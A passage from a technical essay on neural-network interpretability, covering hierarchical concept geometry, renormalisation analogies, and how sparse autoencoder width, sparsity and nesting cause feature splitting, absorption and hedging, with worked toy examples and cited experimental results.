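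Trained models seem to arrange related concepts somewhat like the animals and vehicles in the example. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, studied 25 vision models and 19 language models. They took pairs such as "mammal" and "dog" from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. The average cosine between a parent concept and its child was about 0.72. The vector from parent to child was nearly perpendicular to the parent, and the vectors from a parent to two of its children had an average cosine of about −0.30. In the example with animal, dog and cat, the three corresponding cosines are 0.89, 0 and −1.

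Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. If a parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, the differences between children and parent must add up to zero, so on average they are perpendicular to the parent, and they tend to point away from each other. These figures are therefore weaker evidence of a special arrangement than they appear.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain why broad distinctions might stand out from finer ones. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. Nava and Wyart prove that, for an idealised tree of words, this tendency orders the main axes of variation from coarse to fine. In a small tree of organisms, the first axis was roughly constant, the second separated animals from plants, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from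 trees. They found this pattern in word2vec, an older method for turning words into vectors, and in the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B.

With this ordering, researchers can simplify the activations without choosing groups by hand, by keeping the leading axes and dropping the rest. In the four-object example, the third axis accounts for the least variation, and dropping it makes dog identical to cat and car identical to truck, which leaves the coarse list. However, Nava and Wyart chose their words from WordNet trees, so a human classification still influenced the test. Word statistics are enough to produce the pattern, so it is not evidence that a language model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

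A hierarchy of this kind needs few dimensions. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) considers a tree in which each child differs from its parent in a perpendicular direction and siblings are evenly spread. With L levels and b children per parent, the tree needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions. A tree with ten levels and twenty children per parent has trillions of concepts, but its minimum is 29 dimensions. The minimum is low because the conditions relate a concept only to its ancestors and siblings. Each further level adds one constraint, and distant branches can reuse the same axes, as dogs and cars do. This minimum applies to arranging the concepts in a tree, and recovering several concepts at once would take more dimensions.

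### How physicists coarse-grain

Renormalisation is a set of methods in physics for replacing a detailed description with a coarser one. A standard example is a magnet, modelled as a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Coarse-graining replaces these spins with fewer variables, such as one spin for each block of neighbouring spins. Rescaling then adjusts the units and the strengths of the interactions so that the smaller model still gives the right large-scale predictions. Physicists repeat this process to get a series of increasingly coarse descriptions.

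A single row of spins is simple enough to work out exactly. Let K measure how strongly neighbours tend to agree. With no outside magnetic field, the correlation between neighbours is tanh K, and the correlation between spins two places apart is (tanh K)². If we remove every second spin, the remaining spins behave like a row with a new strength K′, where

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

For K = 1, the new strength is 0.66. The new row has half as many spins, but the remaining spins are correlated exactly as before. K shrinks with every step, so at a large enough scale the spins look independent, although close neighbours in the original row are strongly correlated.

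Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under repeated coarse-graining and irrelevant if it shrinks. They can usually leave irrelevant quantities out of a large-scale description.

The same procedure works less well on a two-dimensional grid. Removing spins there leaves an exact description, but one with interactions between distant spins, as Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. Deleting those interactions simplifies the description but makes its predictions inexact. So even in physics, a coarse description is useful only if its variables are well chosen.

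### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues propose using these ideas to study neural networks, in a programme they call scale-aware interpretability. They distinguish implicit renormalisation, which the network does as it learns and processes information, from explicit renormalisation, which researchers do with a tool.

A clear example of an implicit scale is the noise level in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. The overall composition of an image survives a lot of noise, while textures and edges become clear only when most of the noise is gone. Language models may have several such scales, since the topic of a text changes slowly and the grammar changes from word to word. Explicit scales come from tools such as clustering or sparse autoencoders. As a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows, a broad "scientist" latent may split into separate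 latents for Einstein and Turing.

Both kinds of scale have a cutoff, the finest detail the description keeps. Greenspan and colleagues think a tool's cutoff should be no finer than the network's. In the four-object example, the layer can separate dogs from cats if each picture has one object, but with several objects it is reliable only for animals and vehicles. A tool that reported separate dog and cat strengths for (1, 1, 0) would add detail that the activations do not contain.

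The relevant details depend on what someone wants to predict. Greenspan and colleagues have in mind a procedure that starts with a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and a behaviour to preserve within a stated error. It should return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on that behaviour, and a limit on the effect of everything it discarded. When such a limit holds, they say there is a separation of scales.

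For example, suppose a later output is a weighted sum of the three activations, with a weight of 0.01 on the third. With at most two objects in a picture, the third activation stays between −1 and 1, so ignoring it changes the output by at most 0.01. The coarse description is then good enough for most purposes. If the weight were 10, ignoring the difference between dogs and cats could change the output by 10. The activations and the two groups are the same in both cases, so whether a researcher can safely ignore the detail depends on the weight.

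Greenspan and colleagues want limits like this for safety. Ideally, researchers could show that no discarded detail, including rare and dangerous behaviour, could change an important output by more than a known amount. Good average accuracy is not enough to show this. They also note that their approach could fail if neural networks have an equivalent of what physicists call "dangerously irrelevant" quantities, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect the large-scale behaviour.

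They do not claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics. They compare the splitting of latents to what happens in physics at finer resolution, but they treat dictionary width as a control parameter, like the learning rate or the amount of data, rather than as the scale itself. Changing the width can move an analysis into a different regime, but it doesn't define a direction along which fine features merge into coarse ones. If a network has a single natural scale, they expect it to combine several of the quantities that researchers can currently measure. This reading of the analogy seems right to me, and it means that a larger dictionary doesn't automatically show the same network at higher magnification.

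Most of the programme is still a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues call for a toy model of renormalisation, to do for scale what the earlier toy models did for superposition, and for a general tool to improve on sparse autoencoders. They leave developing both to future work.

The results so far are narrower. Researchers have pruned a toy autoencoder with a method that ranks a network's parameters by how much they affect its output distribution and discards the weakest. Another method applies to very wide networks, which behave like a well-understood statistical model called a Gaussian process. It removes the patterns too weak to learn from the available data and accounts for them by adjusting a single noise parameter. The resulting theory predicts how the error falls on many real datasets. Neither result identifies the features of a language model or puts a limit on what an interpretability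 tool might have missed.

An earlier attempt also gives some reason for caution. In 2014, Mehta and Schwab argued that restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network, perform a kind of renormalisation. Later work suggested that, without further assumptions, these networks do not always find the large-scale features physicists look for.

### Which features are close together?

A more basic objection is that neural networks have no agreed notion of distance. Physicists can group spins into blocks because spins have positions and interact mostly with their neighbours, but the neurons in a layer have no such positions. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention that one physics textbook on deep learning avoids the word "field" for this reason. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post from the same research group, names width, depth and the scale of the data as competing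 scales, and leaves open what "local" should mean.

Possible substitutes include the distance between words in a text and a measure of how similarly the network treats two inputs, but these may give different results. Greenspan and colleagues point out that different choices in physics often lead to the same large-scale theory, but nobody has shown that this is also true of neural networks.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) emphasises that the angle between two feature directions depends on how we measure distance. In the four-object example, we could double the third activation and halve the weights that read it without changing what the network computes. Dog and cat, which looked similar before, would become (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which are perpendicular, while the cosine of dog and car would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. The angles that Shang and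 colleagues report also depend on such a choice, since they first rescale the activations to vary equally in every direction.

A picture of a dog with a truck still gives the same activations as a picture of a cat with a car, and this remains true under any reversible linear change of coordinates. Such a change can alter the angles between directions, so it is more reliable to compare two descriptions by what a decoder can distinguish. But this comparison doesn't show which features to merge, so renormalisation still needs some measure of which features belong together.

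## What happens to learned features as a dictionary grows

A sparse autoencoder is trained only to rebuild activation vectors from a few latents at a time, so it doesn't need a list of concepts or a measure of distance between features. Researchers must still choose the dictionary width, and the latents they find depend on that choice.

### The algorithm

Let x be an activation vector from the network under study. The autoencoder first computes a strength for each latent i,

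z_i = ReLU(u_i · x + b_i),

where u_i is the latent's encoder direction and b_i is a learned constant. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum,

x̂ = c + Σ_i z_i d_i,

where d_i is the latent's decoder direction and c is a constant vector. Researchers usually treat d_i as the candidate feature direction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to minimise the average of

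|x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i z_i |d_i|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length |d_i| because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every z_i and doubling every d_i.

The penalty pushes most latents to zero, but it also shrinks the rest. Suppose x is a single decoder direction of length 1 at strength a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. Every active latent is therefore too low, and any latent with a true strength below λ/2 is set to zero. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths. A batch version keeps the largest strengths across a batch of inputs, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones.

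Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, preferred the autoencoder to more powerful methods for finding sparse dictionaries, partly because it scales to billions of examples and partly because it is weak. Its encoder is about as powerful as one MLP layer, whereas a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

Training doesn't label the latents, so researchers interpret a latent by collecting text that activates it, weakly or strongly, and looking for a common theme. They then check whether changing the latent changes the network's output accordingly. For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' latents seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training text but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the latent. Arabic's share of tokens was 25 percent at the weakest activations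 and 98 percent at the strongest. Setting the latent to zero made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters.

### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They found that one latent in a small dictionary often corresponded to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which they called feature splitting.

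Bricken and colleagues' best-known case involves base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The digit latent made the model less likely to predict another digit next, because two digits in a row would have formed a single token, so a one-digit token is never followed by another digit. The third latent fired on base64 that encoded readable text, which the researchers discovered only by decoding the strings.

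The narrower latents also had narrower effects. A latent in the smallest dictionary fired on "the" in mathematical prose and raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "remainder". The dictionary with 16,384 latents had a narrower version that fired on "the" in machine learning text and raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". The autoencoder isn't trained on the network's predictions, so this is some evidence that the network itself distinguishes machine learning text from other mathematical prose.

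Some latents merged while others divided, so the splits did not form a tidy tree. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, and that a small dictionary summarises that set with less specific features. If so, choosing the right dictionary size matters less than it might seem.

Templeton and colleagues repeated the exercise on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the network, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Some of the new latents had no counterpart in the smaller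 dictionaries. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, but nothing nearby in the smallest one seemed related to it.

The stated widths exaggerate the differences between these dictionaries, because many latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. These "dead" latents made up 2 percent of the smallest dictionary, 35 percent of the middle one and 65 percent of the largest. The largest was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents.

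Whether a concept had its own latent depended heavily on how often it appeared in the text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all. The reconstructions may still have included the missing boroughs, since several broader latents can identify something together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would for New York City.

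Dictionary width therefore works partly as a cutoff on rarity, but it isn't clear whether the cutoff reflects the network or the text used to train the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text that closely resembled Sonnet's own training text, so they could not tell which text determined which concepts got a latent. If it was the dictionary's text, a dictionary trained on medical records would presumably split diseases finely and cities coarsely, even if the network stayed the same.

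A larger dictionary can also split features that have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data consisting of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary with two latents. Makelov and colleagues also found a less orderly split in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model has to track which of two positions a name occupies. At least ten latents shared this property, each firing on a small set of prompts with no evident theme. Nobody appears to have shown that these latents have different functions. The base64 split is more convincing because each latent has its own rule and at least one has its own effect on the model's predictions.

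### Clearer than neurons

To find out how typical the good examples were, one member of Bricken's team rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The sample excluded the 11 percent of latents that never or almost never fired. The rater scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons, and considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score for latents was 12, so at least half of their ranges counted as quite interpretable. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the rater could not guess what the neuron represented.

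Bricken and colleagues also had Claude write an explanation of each latent and neuron, then use it to predict which tokens the latent or neuron would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and again found the latents easier to explain. For 82 percent of the latents they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3, so most of these latents did not simply duplicate a neuron.

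This is good evidence that the latents were easier to interpret than the neurons. It is weaker evidence for superposition, because a good dictionary would also find interpretable latents in a layer like the earlier one for dogs and cars, where the feature directions were perpendicular. The number of latents isn't evidence for superposition either, since researchers choose it. Interpretable latents also may not capture everything the network does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with reconstructions from the dictionary of 4,096 latents, they kept 79 percent of the MLP's contribution to prediction. The largest dictionary kept 94.5 percent.

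Bricken and colleagues found another way for neurons to be mixed without superposition. They trained some models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out overlapping features, and the neurons still responded to several things. This happens because a mixed neuron can give a lower loss than one that responds to a single thing. Suppose that four equally common contexts, A to D, each have a different correct next token, and that a model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

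### The word "short"

Bricken and colleagues noticed that their Arabic latent did not fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and that another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. They attributed this to feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied gaps like this one systematically and called the cause feature absorption.

Chanin and colleagues chose a task with clear right answers, naming the first letter of a word. They gave the language model Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to output. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word and looked for the latent that best matched the probe.

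In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, trained on an early layer, a latent seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of words starting with S on which it fires), was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", even though a probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. A different latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fired instead.

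The decoder direction of the "short" latent contained a little of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine with the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the main one, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero, the model's score for S fell by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent before repeating the test, which showed that the model was using the "starts with S" information in that latent.

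### Why sparsity favours absorption

The explanation is that "short" implies "starts with S". Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for whatever else identifies "short", with both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation vector is s for any other word that starts with S, and s + t for "short". Chanin and colleagues consider a family of dictionaries with two latents and no constants:

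| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | s − δt | s |
| "short" | t | t + δs |

The number δ measures the degree of absorption from 0 to 1. At δ = 0, each latent matches one feature. As δ rises, the first latent responds less to "short" and the second latent takes over the missing part.

For another S word, the strengths are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is s. For "short", they are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

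(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t.

Both reconstructions are exact whatever the value of δ, so the error term cannot tell these dictionaries apart. The penalty can. If "short" has probability q and other S words have probability r, the average total strength is

r + (2 − δ)q,

which is lowest at δ = 1. The dictionary then uses one latent for "short" instead of two, and "starts with S" has a hole in it.

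This calculation ignores the lengths of the decoder directions, and the direction for "short" gets longer as it absorbs. With the formula that Templeton and colleagues used, the penalty for "short" is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). Absorption still lowers this penalty, but from 2 to about 1.41 rather than to 1.

Shi and colleagues point out that the argument compares dictionaries within one family and doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments help because they let training find the solution. They used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and a dictionary of four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then made one feature, present 5 percent of the time, occur only alongside another, present 25 percent of the time. The dictionary now absorbed the common feature into the rare one's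 latent but still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly. By the formula above, full absorption lowers the penalty for the related pair from 0.30 to 0.25.

Absorption also occurs under less idealized conditions. In one variant, the rare feature occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time, so full absorption would wrongly add the parent to some reconstructions. The dictionary learned partial absorption instead, and the parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when both features were present. In another variant, the parent's strength varied. A merged latent can only add parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the parent's latent fired weakly to correct the total and did not fire when the parent was weak.

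TopK autoencoders have no sparsity penalty, but they limit how many latents can be active. Chanin and colleagues tested a batch version with an average of two active latents per input and twelve perpendicular features. From the probabilities they give, an average input has 2.14 active features, slightly more than the two latents allowed. Fully absorbing the one child feature reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90. The dictionary did absorb it, and could then use the freed capacity to reduce error elsewhere.

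The features in all these experiments were perpendicular, and there were fewer of them than dimensions. The encoder could read both features exactly, but the objective still favoured a dictionary that mixed them. A hole in a latent is therefore not evidence of superposition, as Shi and colleagues also note.

### How much absorption there is

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in hundreds of published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also trained their own dictionaries for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including some TopK ones for Llama. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested.

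Chanin and colleagues first had to exclude ordinary splitting from their measure. In one dictionary, for example, "starts with L" had split into one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. This is harmless, since anyone can recognise the two latents and combine them. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on one latent, then on two, and so on, and counted an extra latent as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

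A word counted as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly but none of these latents fired on it, and one other latent took their place. That latent had to have the largest effect on the model's answer, by a margin of at least 1.0, and point at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 0.35 for the Gemma dictionaries, with higher rates in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. A rate of 0.35 would mean that, for about a third of the words the probe recognised, the letter's own latents were off and a more specific latent supplied the letter.

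The true rate could be higher, because the measure misses cases where two latents share the absorbed content or where the main latent still fires weakly. But Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of false positives. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter to the answer position. First letters may also be unusually prone to absorption, because every word implies its first letter without exception. Few concepts have so many perfectly reliable indicators, so the figure of 0.35 shouldn't be carried over to concepts such as deception or bias.

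### What a wider dictionary gains and loses

A wider dictionary can separate things that a narrower one mixed, as it did with base64. It can also break up a concept that the narrower one had nearly whole. A latent for "short" can absorb "starts with S" only if the dictionary has room for a latent for "short", and a wider dictionary has room for more such words. (Narrow dictionaries have a fault of their own, called hedging, in which one latent merges features that tend to occur together.)

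Chanin and colleagues saw a practical effect of this when they tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's real first letter and switching on the latent for another letter. The edits worked better with the coarser dictionaries of 16,000 latents than with those of 65,000.

The number of active latents involves a similar trade-off. The first-letter latents had high precision and low recall when few latents were active, and the reverse when many were. The best F1 scores came at roughly 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best number varied by letter.

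More sparsity is sometimes a clear improvement. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* examines a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. An autoencoder divided it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger L1 penalty, the third latent weakened and the other two grew. Neither orientation implies the other, so there was no general latent for a more specific one to absorb. The same penalty would probably make a "starts with S" latent fail to respond to some words that start with S, because latents for specific words can absorb it.

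Absorption is also harder to repair than splitting. A researcher needs one extra latent to recover "starts with L" from its two halves, which in a typical case raised the F1 score by about 0.08. Each further latent added less than 0.01, because an absorbing latent usually covers just one word. Researchers can't see the exceptions from the main latent's label or from the examples on which it fires most strongly, which all fit the label. Chanin and colleagues worry about this for safety monitoring, where a latent that seems to track deceptive behaviour might not fire on a kind of deception that has its own latent.

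The linear probe had a higher average F1 score than the best latents at both widths, and it correctly classified "short". A single direction in the activations could therefore detect "starts with S", including on words where the corresponding latent failed. In this case at least, the failure came from the dictionary, and a researcher who looked only at latents would have attributed it to the network.

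## How training choices create or remove splitting

Feature absorption gets worse as a dictionary widens, but narrow dictionaries mix features, and so do dictionaries with the wrong sparsity level. To find out how much of this comes from the dictionary rather than the network, researchers have varied the training method while keeping the network fixed, and have applied the same methods to untrained networks.

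### Too few latents

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied dictionaries with fewer latents than the data has features. Its simplest case has two perpendicular features, each with strength 1, and one latent. The second feature (the child) never occurs without the first (the parent), just as "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

Suppose that 30 percent of inputs contain only the parent, 10 percent contain both features and the rest contain neither. The latent has a direction l of length 1, which it uses both to read the activation vector x and to rebuild it, so the reconstruction is (l · x)l. If l is the parent's direction, the reconstruction is exact for the parent alone and leaves out the child when both are present. The average squared error is 0.1. If we tilt l towards the child by an angle θ, the error becomes

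0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ),

which is lowest at about 17°, where it is 0.070. The best single latent is therefore a mixture, and a parent on its own comes back with a false child component of 0.28. If the percentages are swapped, so that the parent usually comes with the child, the best angle is 40°, which is nearly an even blend.

Chanin and colleagues call this hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it is tilted. Hedging can also occur when neither feature implies the other. In their toy experiments, the latent took on a positive share of the second feature when the two occurred together more often than chance, and a negative share when they occurred together less often. A strong penalty did remove the positive share in these experiments. With two latents, training recovered both features. The features were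 perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space, so the mixing came entirely from the width of the dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and training it further, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old latent carries part of a feature and a new latent then learns that feature, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the result was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than for larger ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width they tried. One new latent fired on links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of that new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that appears mainly in such links.

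Random directions are a weak baseline, though, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and learned latents probably share those directions even without hedging. The steep fall as width increases is therefore better evidence of hedging than the small value that remains at 65,536.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* by varying L0, the average number of active latents per input. Researchers often treat L0 as a free choice and compare training methods by plotting reconstruction error against it.

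The first toy model had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two active at a time. One feature was correlated with the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first, with the same sign as the correlation, even though training started from the correct solution. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

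A smaller case shows why training moves away from the correct answer. Suppose that 40 percent of inputs contain only feature f₁, 40 percent contain both f₁ and f₂, and the rest contain neither. The dictionary has two latents but can use only one at a time. If each latent matches one feature, the dictionary misses a feature whenever both are present, and the average error is 0.4. If the first latent points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, the error falls to 0.154. The error falls to zero if the first latent stays on f₁ and the second represents the pair, which is another case of absorption.

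Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained dictionaries on 50 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active. At an L0 of 11, the dictionary learned the true features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, but the error was only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0. On the usual plot, the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than the wrong one. At an L0 of 18, some latents also mixed features, but many were correct. When L0 was lowered to 11 during training, the dictionary learned the true features, but when it was raised from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

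Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from the average overlap between decoder directions, because in their toy models this overlap was lowest at the true L0. They trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and dictionaries with an L0 near 200 also did best on a set of more than 100 concept-detection tasks. Most published dictionaries they checked had an L0 below 100.

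I find the warning about low values more convincing than the figure of 200. Related concepts can have overlapping directions in the network itself, and a measure that rewards perpendicular latents would count that overlap as an error. In one layer of Gemma, the overlap barely changed across a wide range of L0. The first-letter study showed that the best L0 also depends on the concept. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents were firing too often and others too rarely. If so, no single setting is right for the whole dictionary.

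The best L0 also changes with dictionary width. With only 25 latents for the 50 toy features, the least mixed dictionaries had an L0 near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. So if a researcher compares a narrow dictionary with a wide one at the same L0, that L0 is probably wrong for at least one of them, and the error causes part of the difference between their latents.

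### Several widths in one dictionary

Since every width has its own faults, one response is to train several widths together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the first m of them must rebuild the input on their own for each m in a list M of sizes. The loss is

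L = Σ_{m ∈ M} |x − c − Σ_{i ≤ m} z_i d_i|² + αL_aux,

where the strengths z_i, decoder directions d_i and constant vector c are as before. The term L_aux, with weight α, keeps latents from going permanently silent. Early latents take part in every reconstruction, so they have to be broadly useful, while later ones can specialise.

The "short" example shows how this discourages absorption. In the earlier notation, "short" is s + t, where s stands for "starts with S", and δ is the degree of absorption. If the smallest prefix contains only the "starts with S" latent, it produces (1 − δ)s instead of s + t, and the squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption therefore adds δ² to the error in the smallest prefix, even though the full dictionary can still rebuild everything.

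Bussmann and colleagues trained a nested dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, with sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. With an average of 40 active latents, its absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary batch TopK dictionary. The nested dictionary needed an average of one latent per letter, while the ordinary one needed three. Its reconstructions explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72, and training took about 50 percent longer.

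Both dictionaries used the same network and training text, so changing the loss was enough to avoid most of the absorption in the ordinary dictionary. However, the nested design showed no clear advantage on models trained on chess and Othello, where researchers can check latents against facts about the board. It did somewhat worse on these models at high L0.

Nesting also reintroduces hedging, because the smallest prefix is itself a narrow dictionary. If it has one latent for inputs of the form s and s + t, its error is lowest when that latent tilts towards t, as with the single latent for a parent and child. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with one parent feature and three children. When the inner reconstruction dominated training, the encoder of the parent's latent gained positive components of the children. Without an inner reconstruction, absorption made those components negative.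 The two effects nearly cancelled when the inner error had a weight of 0.25.

This balance depends on how common the children are. When they occurred in 2, 20 and 50 percent of the inputs containing the parent, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common one. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level. This did better than both ordinary dictionaries and equally weighted nested ones on concept detection, splitting and one test of removing a single concept. Heavier inner weights did better on a second removal test, which should measure much the same thing, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

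The researcher also chooses the nested sizes, so the levels of a Matryoshka dictionary may not correspond to levels in the network. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead builds the order into the encoder using matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones didn't.

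### Dictionaries for random networks

All these designs assume that the network contains features to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked what happens when it has learned none. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK dictionaries with 32 active latents on five versions of each model:

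- the trained model
- the model at the start of training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a model with random weights but the trained token vectors
- a control in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector

A language model wrote explanations of 100 latents per dictionary from examples, then used each explanation to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other text. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and randomised versions, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

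A randomised network can produce interpretable latents because it still gives each token a consistent vector. A latent that fires only on "dog" is easy to explain, even if the network has learned nothing about dogs. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the largest version studied has 4,096 dimensions, so some token vectors must overlap even before training. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve this structure in the input, or even make it sparser, and they found some support for both explanations in toy experiments.

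The trained and randomised networks did differ on one measure, the variety of tokens their latents responded to. In trained models, this variety was greater in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while latents in randomised models tended to keep responding to only one or a few tokens. An average interpretability score doesn't show this difference because simple latents can score as well as abstract ones.

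### Dictionaries with random directions

The opposite control keeps the trained network and restricts what the dictionary can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) begins with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, which had random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Every dictionary had a width and L0 that matched the data.

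When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. Batch TopK, Matryoshka and a design with a learned threshold for each latent recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common features.

This test is hard because, with 20 of 3,200 features active, the compressed sensing formula k log(n/k) gives about 101 dimensions before any constant factor, which left little or no room to spare. Still, TopK succeeded when features were equally common, which shows that the data were enough to determine the directions. The other designs failed because of how they were trained, and setting L0 correctly did not prevent this, although it had when the features were perpendicular.

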